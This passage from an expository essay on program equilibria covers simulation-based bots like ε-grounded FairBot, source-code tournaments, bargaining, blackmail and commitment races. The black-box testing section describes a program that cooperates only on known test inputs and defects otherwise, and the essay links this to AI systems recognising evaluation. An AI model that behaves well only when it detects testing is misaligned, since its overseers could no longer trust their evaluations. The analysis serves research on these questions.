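    return X(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

### Why it halts

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. The first copy has a 10% chance of returning C at once. Otherwise it simulates the second copy, which also has a 10% chance of returning C at once, and so on. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for n = 50 and approaches zero as n grows. The program therefore halts with probability 1, but its running time has no fixed upper limit. Summing (1 − ε)ⁿ over all n ≥ 1 gives the expected number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here.

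The chain can end only when a program returns C, and every program above it copies that C. So the two programs always cooperate, however small ε is. They can have different values of ε, and one can even be MimicBot, since the chain ends as long as one of the two has a random exit.

Filan finds this wasteful. When ε is tiny, the programs call each other for a long time before reaching a predictable answer, while the length of a proof by Löb's theorem doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could detect the pattern. It could draw the depth of the chain at random without running the simulations, or determine that every level copies a C and return C immediately.

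### What an opponent can gain

Let q be the probability that an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 3 if the other side cooperates and loses 1 if she cooperates herself, so the opponent's average payoff is:

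3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + q(2 − 3ε)

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it a payoff of 2. If ε is above 2/3, FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent gets more by defecting. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium whenever ε is at most 2/3.

ε-grounded FairBot itself averages q(2 + ε) − ε. Against DefectBot, q is 0, so DefectBot gets 3ε and ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε. This makes it exploitable, unlike FairBot and DupocBot. Among deterministic programs, a cooperating pair that someone could exploit would not be an equilibrium. Here the exploiter succeeds only some of the time, and 3ε is less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

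The designer chooses how much to risk, but a lower risk means longer simulations:

| ε | Expected simulations between two copies | DefectBot gets | ε-grounded FairBot gets against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in that first round, just as ε-grounded FairBot loses a little when it cooperates without running its opponent. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way and remain exactly as exploitable as before, provided they respond only to the opponent's last move. Filan notes that this rules out "win-stay, lose-switch", which also depends on its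 own last move.

### Programs that act alike

ε-grounded FairBot treats two opponents the same if they act alike against it, even if they act differently against other programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* counts this property as one of its main advantages. FairBot and DupocBot nearly had this property, but their moves depended on what they could prove. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with both CupodTrollBot and the rewritten version that compares texts directly, because both return C when it runs them.

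It still has to run them, and the original CupodTrollBot goes through every possible proof of up to k symbols before it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what a program does. For CupodTrollBot, that computation could be vastly longer than any proof that DupocBot would accept. The way an opponent is written therefore still matters if the simulator has limited time, since two programs with the same outputs can take very different times to produce them. (The simulator also needs to give its opponent the same input as in the real match, so that the opponent can't recognise the test and behave well only then.)

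ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, where it could get 3 by defecting. To find out whether an opponent's cooperation is conditional, it would have to run the opponent against a second program as well. If both players did this, each simulation could start two more, and the number of simulations could grow without end.

Oesterheld isn't sure how much this failure to exploit CooperateBot matters, because a designer might submit CooperateBot as part of a larger plan. Suppose she picks at random from an endless list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates with anyone who cooperates with the first, the third with anyone who cooperates with the second, and so on. She picks the first with probability ε, and each later program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. By defecting against any program on the list, her opponent gains 1 if she picked that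 program but loses 3 if she picked the next one. The expected loss is larger if 3(1 − ε) is more than 1, so her opponent should cooperate even with CooperateBot if ε is again below 2/3. The list works much like ε-grounded FairBot, except that the designer makes the random choice before the match.

Filan replies that most things an agent meets aren't players. An agent that treated his water bottle as a possible CooperateBot would be in trouble. Oesterheld accepts that the agent has to judge whether anyone is simulating what it does to the water bottle and will respond to the result. Such a simulation is much more plausible when the opponent's designer knows the literature on program games.

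### Simulation against proof

A designer who prefers simulation may meet one who prefers proof. Oesterheld (2022) shows that their programs can cooperate, in the note on compatibility whose definition of a program game appeared earlier. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and G be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □G → F (FairBot's code)
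2. F → G (ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot)
3. □G → G (from lines 1 and 2)
4. G (from line 3, by Löb's theorem)

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This statement follows directly from the code of ε-grounded FairBot, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here.

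PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets only 3ε, instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, ε-grounded FairBot meets this requirement and the two cooperate.

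With that change, and ε no higher than 2/3, any pairing of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot is a program equilibrium. Designers can therefore cooperate without first agreeing on a method, whereas CliqueBot would defect against all four. The result assumes that the proof-based programs can use proofs of any length, so it doesn't show how PrudentBot would do if proof length were limited.

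### Three or more players

If three players all submit ε-grounded FairBots, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts two more unless it exits at random, so if ε is 0.1, the process has only a 1 in 9 chance of ever halting.

A program can sometimes deter defection by simulating only one of its opponents. Suppose that in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including her own, and each defector adds 2 to her own payoff only. Each player's program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies its action. If one player defects instead, the others will often defect too, which makes defection unprofitable as long as ε is at most 1/3.

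This doesn't work when the players have to know whom to punish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 acts as a kind of referee, who can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If the referee simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it, or may have been responding to a defection by player 3 in a simulation further down. In the second case, punishing player 2 would reward the player who started it.

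Their solution is for each program to decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. Suppose every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, and ε is 0.1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, which is two here, and then does the following:

1. It runs all the programs on the list starting from 0.04. They see a number below ε at once, so they act without simulating anyone.
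2. It runs them all on the list starting from 0.35. They first simulate step 1, and then act on what they saw.
3. It chooses its own action after seeing the results of both steps.

This amounts to a repeated game played inside the programs. The simulated programs can't detect that they are simulations, because a shortened list looks like any other list of random numbers. The same simulations recur, so the programs need to store the results. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

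Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that use the shared list. For a small enough ε, these programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, if each player gets strictly more than her threat point. The shared numbers can serve as the coin toss for the two friends choosing between opera and football, so the theorem covers some payoffs that Tennenholtz's doesn't. A program might use private random numbers to hide a defection, but the simulations flag any program that does this, and the others can punish it.

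### What simulation misses without shared randomness

If each program has its own random numbers, the players can't always punish a defector together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does.

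One pirate who hires a lawyer can't stop a defector, but any two who both hire lawyers can limit the third to 9. A program that compares texts in Tennenholtz's way can therefore sustain the equal split of 10 each. It hires a lawyer whenever another pirate's text differs from its own, and both honest pirates always notice the difference.

Suppose the pirates simulate each other, and pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two run her program on separate random numbers, so each sees her defect in 3/4 of cases, independently of the other and of what she really does. Both therefore hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, she still averages about 10.66.

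More simulations don't solve the problem, because Pirate 1 can defect only when her own chain of simulations happens to run deep, and the others see this only when theirs run deeper. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only by running each other can't sustain the equal split, provided none of them punishes an opponent by refusing to halt. A program that compares texts is fragile, but it can sustain the equal split here.

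The limit doesn't apply to games where a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games the punishers don't have to act at the same moment, because each punishment hurts the defector whether or not the other occurs. Simulation without shared numbers can then sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently and that exceed their threat points. In the referee's game, which is of this kind, a player who defects gains 5 but loses 3 to the referee and another 3 when the remaining player defects in response. If ε is below 1/6, the others detect the defection often enough to make it unprofitable.

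In other games it can help to run the opponent more than once. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and he can either be greedy and keep it all or be fair and return $4. If she sends the money whenever one simulation shows him being fair, he does best by being greedy a quarter of the time, which earns him $2.25 on average instead of the $2 he would get by always being fair. If she requires two independent simulations to show him being fair, being greedy a quarter of the time earns him only about $1.69 on average, and he does best by always being fair.

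### Paying to simulate

Each simulation may reduce Player 1's payoff. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied such games in a 2023 paper. Cooper and colleagues distinguish that paper from their own because in it only one player can simulate the other.

Suppose player 1 in the $3 game can pay $0.30 to learn exactly what player 2 will do. If he were always fair, she would send the money without checking, but if she never checked, he would always be greedy. In equilibrium she checks two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money unchecked, while he is greedy 10% of the time. She averages $3.60 whether or not she checks, and he averages $2 whether he is fair or greedy. Both do better than if she kept the $3, but he is sometimes greedy because checking costs money.

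### Tournaments of programs that read source code

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read and run each other's source. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' source and chose at random. One commenter then reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, and the order changed. These are six of the entries:

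| Entrant or program | What it did | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | chose at random, with equal chances | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | chose at random, with equal chances | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | copied its opponent if the opponent passed an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | cooperated only with programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
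| CooperateBot | always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Luck clearly affected the original ranking. Two other entries did exactly what CooperateBot did, and they scored 26 and 28.

Cooperation didn't do well in the reruns either. Selbram's program was a MimicBot that also checked how its opponent reproduced its own source. Selbram had expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program defected against everyone in the original tournament. Quinn's program cooperated with the three constant cooperators and defected against the rest. The *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* announcement had included a sample program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with a particular CooperateBot. Quinn's program could pass that test and still defect against the sample program.

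Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice might exceed the time limit and lose a point. One entrant's program, which tested each opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, ran out of time against Quinn's. The delay didn't change the output of Quinn's program, but it made the program slower to simulate.

The field was small, and many entrants submitted very simple programs. One commenter predicted that random programs would do badly in a second tournament, because other programs could easily detect them and defect. The results reflect which programs people happened to submit more than which program is best.

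Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs. A program that ran too long was disqualified, and many programs searched their opponent's text for a phrase that signalled cooperation. Each person could submit up to three programs, and people could bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that cooperated only with the third, and bet on the third.

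Oesterheld wrote up a test of ε-grounded FairBot in a tournament of this kind in 2018. Under the payoffs used here, its score would depend on the other entrants. With ε at 0.05, it averages about 0.98 against a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability, while DefectBot averages 1.5. Against ε-grounded FairBot, a copy gets 2 and DefectBot gets 0.15. If these are the only two kinds of opponent, ε-grounded FairBot outscores DefectBot when more than about 22% of the opponents are ε-grounded FairBots.

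## The rock that demands nine dollars

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a constant program gets little from an opponent that responds to it. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and defecting is also the best reply to a defector. In bargaining, however, a player who turns down a greedy demand usually loses money, so a program that makes the same greedy demand of everyone may get it.

In the ultimatum game, which economists study, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If she accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1 because refusing would leave her with nothing, so a proposer who knows she follows CDT offers $1 and keeps $9. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes an updateless LDT responder whose policy is to refuse anything below $9. A CDT proposer who simulates her discovers this and offers her $9. If both agents use LDT, it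 isn't clear who should give way.

The LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which both players have the same role. Each names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount she named. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose an LDT agent knows that her opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Nothing her procedure returns will change the number on the rock. She can name $1 and get it, or name more and get nothing, so she names $1 and the rock gets $9. An FDT agent defects against CooperateBot by the same reasoning. If her opponent is instead a second LDT agent, the two are in identical positions, so they average the same amount, which is at most $5 because they never share more than $10. Against an opponent who names $1 when facing the rock, the rock therefore gets at least $4 more than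 an LDT agent would on average.

If two designers submitted these players as programs, the rock and the agent who gives way to it would form a program equilibrium. No program gets more than $1 against a fixed demand of $9, and no program can get more than $9 from anyone. Two programs that always name $5 are also in equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't determine how the players will split the money.

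### A rival for every agent

The post extends the argument to any agent X, whatever theory X follows. It asks what X does against the $9 rock:

1. If X always names $1, consider the problem of playing against X. By symmetry, X averages at most $5 in this problem, while the rock gets $9.
2. If X sometimes names more than $1, consider the problem of playing against the $9 rock. X averages less than $1, while a rock marked "$1" gets $1.

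One commenter objects that an agent doesn't have to do as well as her opponent to be rational, only as well as anyone else would in her place. The argument meets this standard, because in each case the rock takes X's place and faces the opponent X would have faced. (The $9 rock would get nothing against another $9 rock, but the argument never uses that match.)

Other commenters call the result a "no free lunch" theorem and find it unsurprising, since a designer can build a problem against any theory. But the opponent in the first case is another agent following X and playing for money, not a device for punishing X, and anyone who recommends a decision theory should expect its followers to meet each other. The post also disputes the more specific belief that an LDT agent can never regret her theory because she could always imitate whatever does better. Imitation fails here if the opponent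 knows the agent had a choice. An LDT opponent would refuse $1 from an agent who had turned herself into a $9 rock, or who had built a robot to name $9 for her.

### How the opponent recognises a rock

Another commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* says the game isn't fair in LDT's sense, because the opponent gives in to a rock but not to a reasoner who demands the same amount. The commenter compares it to a game that pays $100 to everyone except those who have ever followed LDT.

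Whether this is right depends on how the opponent recognises a rock. If she gives way to anything that would name $9 against every possible opponent, she is responding to behaviour, though not only to behaviour in this match. Under the broad wording of fairness, such a game is fair, because payoffs may depend on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. An agent could win it, as the rock does, by adopting the policy of always naming $9.

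Alternatively, the opponent might give way only to natural rocks, which nobody made to get money from her. No definition of fairness covers this, because the program "return 9" has the same source and behaviour whether a designer wrote it for this match or it came about by accident. An opponent who treats the two cases differently is responding to the program's history, which she couldn't learn even by reading its full source.

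The post's author replies that if a game against an LDT agent is unfair, LDT agents shouldn't count as fair players either. It makes little sense to praise a theory for winning all fair games if those exclude games against its own followers. This is a good objection to defending LDT by appeal to fairness, but the commenter also has an argument that doesn't rely on fairness. People who want the $9 can't get it by building a rock, because an LDT opponent will treat the rock as their attempt to get it. An LDT agent then does no worse than anything else they could have built. This argument works only if the opponent knows where the rock came from or has a policy that works without knowing this.

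### A rock that somebody put there

A rock has no use for money, so a commenter concludes that there are only two possibilities. Either nobody placed the rock, and the LDT agent has no rival who could have outdone her, or somebody painted the number on it and put it in front of her, in which case that person is the real player and placing the rock was their move.

People's ordinary behavior fits this distinction. Arbital remarks that nobody should reject a field's "offer" because it yields an unfair amount of grain. Refusing to harvest a poor field won't improve it. People in experiments also seem to care whether anyone chose the low offer. Arbital reports that responders are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the rules prevent the proposer from offering more.

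A player who profits from being mistaken for a rock will try to look like one. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that a driver swerves for a rolling boulder, and also for an animal too simple to model her thoughts. This gives other agents a reason to disguise themselves as boulders or to avoid modelling anyone in detail. Another commenter says that they can also send a boulder in their place. For example, a company may give its customer service staff no authority to agree to anything, so that arguing with them achieves nothing.

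A defender of LDT replies that an agent who turns herself into a rock for one interaction and collects the money afterwards is still an agent, and so is someone who sends a minion. The responder can use this to classify the rock if she knows its history. If she doesn't, she has to estimate the probability that somebody placed it, and her opponent will try to keep that estimate low.

### Refusing just often enough

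Yudkowsky suggested a policy for the ultimatum game that works without knowing where the rock came from. The responder decides what split she considers fair, say $5 each. She accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers only some of the time, so that the proposer gains nothing on average by offering less. If he demands $9 and she accepts with probability just under 5/9, he averages just under $5.

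Arbital gives a formula for the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars when q is below 5:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of exactly 1, every greedy demand would earn exactly $5 on average, and the proposer would have no reason to prefer a fair offer. The extra 0.01 makes greedier demands earn slightly less:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
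|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.2% of the time | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Refusing every offer below $5 would also deter greed, but then even a one-cent disagreement about what is fair could lose both players the whole $10. Under the formula, a proposer who believes his fair share is $6 still completes the deal five times out of six. Real people refuse more often than the formula does. In one set of results that Arbital gives, responders accepted $1 only 20% of the time, so a proposer who demanded $9 would have averaged $1.80.

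Under this policy, an agent facing the $9 rock in the symmetrical game names $1 with probability just under 5/9 and otherwise names $5, which leaves both sides with nothing. The rock therefore averages just under $5. Two agents with this policy both name $5 and get $5 each, so the rock no longer does better against such an agent than a copy of the agent does.

This loses her money when she meets a natural rock, because she averages about $0.56 instead of the $1 she could have had. She therefore falls under the second case of the argument about X, since a rock marked "$1" would do better. The argument still holds, but she falls short by about $0.44, while an agent who always gives in falls short by at least $4.

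Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common natural rocks are. Let n be the share of her opponents that are natural $9 rocks. The others know her policy and will disguise themselves as $9 rocks if that earns them more than $5. If she always accepts, they all disguise themselves and she averages $1. If she refuses just often enough to make the disguise unprofitable, they ask for $5 instead and she averages about (5/9)n + 5(1 − n), which is more than $1 whenever n is below 90%. If the disguise costs c dollars, she can refuse less often, accepting with any probability below (5 + c)/9, and once c is above 4 she can always accept.

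An agent can lose much more when a refusal causes damage. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, a driver who swerves gets 0, and if both go straight, each loses 90. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would average 5. To keep the average gain of a driver who has committed to going straight below 5, the agent has to swerve with probability just under 95%. If she follows the same policy with natural boulders, she drives into about one in twenty and loses an average of 4.5 per boulder.

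The post on giving in to threats recommends treating a stone with a threat written on it like any other player, ignoring its internals. When commenters raised the boulder example, the post's author explained that "stone" meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. The author said an LDT agent would swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody created to influence her. This answer is sensible, but it makes the rock's origin relevant again.

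Repeated offers cause another problem. Suppose a proposer offers $1, and the responder accepts half the time. If she refuses, he offers $5 and she accepts. He averages $7 and she averages $3. She could prevent this by announcing that she will never consider a second offer, but then she would miss deals where the other side had honestly learned something new. One commenter couldn't find a policy that allows honest second offers without inviting dishonest ones.

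The policy also takes a fair split as given. Arbital suggests the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing gains according to what each player contributes, but says that nobody has derived the whole arrangement from a decision theory. Yudkowsky proposed the policy in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that a bargaining rule that never wastes anything gives players some reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky's policy wastes a little whenever players disagree, to remove that reason.

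### Mechanical blackmail

Someone who is threatened also has to decide whether to reward a greedy demand, but refusing may cost far more than $10. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She predicts the agent's choice perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

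When the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer foresees this, so she starts the program. An FDT agent instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. If her procedure returns "pay" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer sends it and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer never sends it and the agent loses nothing, so the agent refuses.

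Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes a mistake, and wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability e. Refusing then costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses if e is below 0.1%. She does this even with the letter in her hand, when refusing is certain to cost her $1,000,000. "Functional Decision Theory" works through an error rate of 0.09%, where refusing costs $900, and correctly concludes that she refuses. It then says that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, which doesn't fit its own arithmetic, because refusing would cost only $110. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.11%:

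| Chance that a refuser gets the letter | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pays |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | pays |

Schwarz describes the traditional view that blackmail is one of several situations where it would be better to be irrational. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who foresaw the danger would pay to bind herself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that FDT agents don't need to bind themselves.

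### A blackmailer who doesn't predict

The last row of the table describes a blackmailer who starts the program whatever she expects the agent to do. Her demand is as fixed as "$1,000" painted on a rock. Refusing no longer prevents the letter, so the FDT agent pays.

Even a small chance of meeting a blackmailer who ignores predictions is enough to change the agent's policy. Suppose she will meet one blackmailer, who ignores predictions with probability f and otherwise predicts perfectly, and she can't tell which kind she faces. A policy of paying costs her $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000f on average, so she should pay when f is above 0.1%.

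The blackmailer faces a similar calculation, because publication costs her $1,000,000 too. If a share r of her targets refuse, blackmailing everyone earns her an average of $1,000(1 − r) − $1,000,000r per target. This is positive only if r is below about 0.1%, so indiscriminate blackmail loses money if targets refuse even occasionally. Each side does best if the other adapts to it. Ignoring predictions is profitable for blackmailers if nearly all targets pay, and paying is the better policy for targets if nearly all blackmailers ignore predictions.

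The target could also refuse at random. If she pays slightly less often than 1,000 times in 1,001, a blackmailer who ignores predictions loses money on average. Each letter then costs the target about $2,000 on average, twice the cost of always paying but far less than the cost of always refusing. This deters blackmailers who know her policy and care about the money, but not one who has already committed herself.

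An older LessWrong post, *The Blackmail Equation*, sets out a model by Yudkowsky in which the blackmailer wins by choosing a conditional policy. A Baron threatens to reveal his affair with a Countess unless she pays him 10. Revealing it would cost each of them 100. He considers four policies, and for each one works out what she would do if she took it as fixed:

| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
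|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | pay | 10 | −10 |

He chooses the last policy, and she pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it wouldn't matter to him if doing so were even more expensive. This works only if she believes he would carry it out, which a commenter considers the hardest part of the problem in practice.

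Yudkowsky says that the Baron holds a "superior epistemic vantage", because his policy responds to what the Countess does while she takes his policy as given. Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage over the person choosing the boxes. Two players can't both have this advantage. As the discussion *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond* notes, if the Countess's policy also depends on the Baron's, each has to model the other's model, and the reasoning never ends. But she can avoid the regress by refusing unconditionally. With the same payoffs, if he now adapts to her and takes her refusal as fixed, his best policy is to keep quiet, and both get 0.

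### The race to commit first

One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* says, "Who precommits first wins." If the Baron binds himself to his threat before the Countess binds herself to refuse, her later vow won't help. Another commenter replies that a program can't commit first or second, because its source already determines what it will do in every situation. On that view, a commitment matters when the other player learns of it. The two positions differ less than they seem to. If the Countess's source makes her refuse whatever she learns, the Baron gains nothing by threatening early. If it makes her give in to threats she learns about, she will lose to anyone whose threat reaches her.

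Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general danger. The post uses "consequentialist" for an agent who looks only at the expected consequences of her options and ignores how those options came about. Such an agent threatens others when she expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats herself. When two of them drive at each other, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins. Who counts as first depends on what each agent learns about the other while thinking, not on clock time, because she yields to whatever commitments she has discovered by the time she chooses. An agent can therefore gain by committing before she learns much about the other side. In Agent Simulates Predictor, too, an agent lost money by working out what her counterpart had done.

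The danger is that both sides may commit without knowing about each other's commitments. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example with less reckless agents, in which two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for a fair division. Neither wants to exploit anyone, but when they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they fight. They would have done better to study the question for longer before committing, but each was afraid of committing too late.

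Defenders of the mixed policy think sensible agents wouldn't race to commit. A player who commits to demanding $9 averages less than $5 against the policy, however early he commits, so he has no reason to do it. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* answers that the threatener can reason the same way as the target. Each adopts a policy that doesn't depend on the other's and hopes the other will adapt, the target by giving in and the threatener by making no threats. There may be reasons to expect targets to prevail, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but the commenter thinks there may also be reasons to expect threateners to. The calculation with n above assumed that every opponent except the natural rocks would adapt to the agent.

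*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on the idea that an agent could stay out of the race by not thinking about her opponent until she had settled her own policy. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that if both sides race and their demands are slightly incompatible, a good rule can stop the small overlap from leading to disaster. The mixed policy already does this in the ultimatum game, where the players lose the deal only one time in six when a demand is $1 too high.

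A third player can also protect the target, if that player commits in time. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess's brother might promise to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses a three-player game in which the third player can cancel a threat by committing before the threat is made. If the third player commits only after the other two, the threat works because the target can't count on the help.

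Players can also try to make a clash less harmful without settling who should give way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies binding agreements, made before the game, to replace it with one that has the same strategic structure but where every outcome is better for all players than the matching outcome in the original. The players gain however they would have played, so they don't have to agree on a prediction or reveal what they believe. But a player who would have done worse than the other in the original game can expect to do worse in the new one too, and both players must sign the agreement before either has irrevocably committed to not giving way.

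## Programs that see only part of each other

A player who faces a rock marked "$9" knows exactly what it will do, even if she can't tell who put it there. Players usually know much less about each other. A company may deal with a rival for years without reading its bylaws, and anyone can question a language model without seeing its internal workings. Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to these cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code.

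The belief lists the programs that the opponent might be and gives each a probability. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief a program receives when the opponent submits a given program. The receiving program works out whether it would cooperate with each listed program if it were certain that program was its opponent. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level, a number between 0 and 1.

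DupocBot cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to its opponent being a copy of itself and 30% to its opponent being DefectBot. The opponents it would cooperate with, here only the copy, have a total probability of 0.7. With a caution level of 0.6, it cooperates, and it gets −1 if the opponent is DefectBot, so it is no longer unexploitable. With a caution level of 0.8, it defects even if the opponent is a copy.

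### Changes that the opponent can't see

Information about an opponent helps only if it changes when the opponent's action changes. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this idea in a theorem. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program she submits, any belief it receives, and any action, she can switch to a program that takes that action when given that belief, without changing her opponent's belief about her.

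Suppose both players have undetectable deviations. Then, if neither player randomises, the only outcomes that programs can produce in equilibrium are the Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take two programs in equilibrium. Player 1's program plays a and player 2's program plays b.
2. Let x be player 1's best action against b.
3. Player 1 has undetectable deviations, so some other program plays x on the belief that her program receives, and player 2's program receives the same belief about her as before.
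4. Player 2's program has the same input as before, so it still plays b.
5. By switching programs, player 1 would get what x earns against b. No switch pays in equilibrium, so a must already earn as much as x.
6. The same argument applies to player 2. Each action is a best reply to the other, so together they are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Every such Nash equilibrium also remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit a constant program that plays that player's part. These programs ignore their beliefs, so neither player gains by switching to another program.

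In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem rules out every outcome except mutual defection. Only one player needs to have undetectable deviations, since the first five steps show that she defects. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too. The original dominance argument requires the other player's action to stay fixed, which is true again when deviations are undetectable.

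If a player's opponent can read her full source code, she can't deviate undetected, because any replacement program would look different. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it lets her opponent respond to the change.

### Testing a black box

Suppose player 2 can't read player 1's program but can run it on a hundred test inputs, and player 2's program sees only the results. Player 1 could submit a program that stores the hundred inputs, cooperates on each of them and defects on everything else. If the input in the real match isn't one of the hundred, the test results are the same as those of a program that would cooperate in the real match too, so player 2 can't punish the defection.

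If the real input is one of the hundred test inputs, a program that defects on it will also defect in the test, so player 1 can't hide the defection even though player 2 knows nothing about the program's source code. Testing can therefore deter defection only if a program can't distinguish the real inputs from the test inputs. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

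ε-grounded FairBot meets this condition because it runs its opponent on the input from the real match. It skips the test with probability ε, and the earlier limit of two thirds on ε means that testing a third of the time is enough to deter defection.

### Eight programs that know their opponent

To measure how much information cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players choose from the same eight programs. Four of these are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The other four test how their opponent treats other programs:

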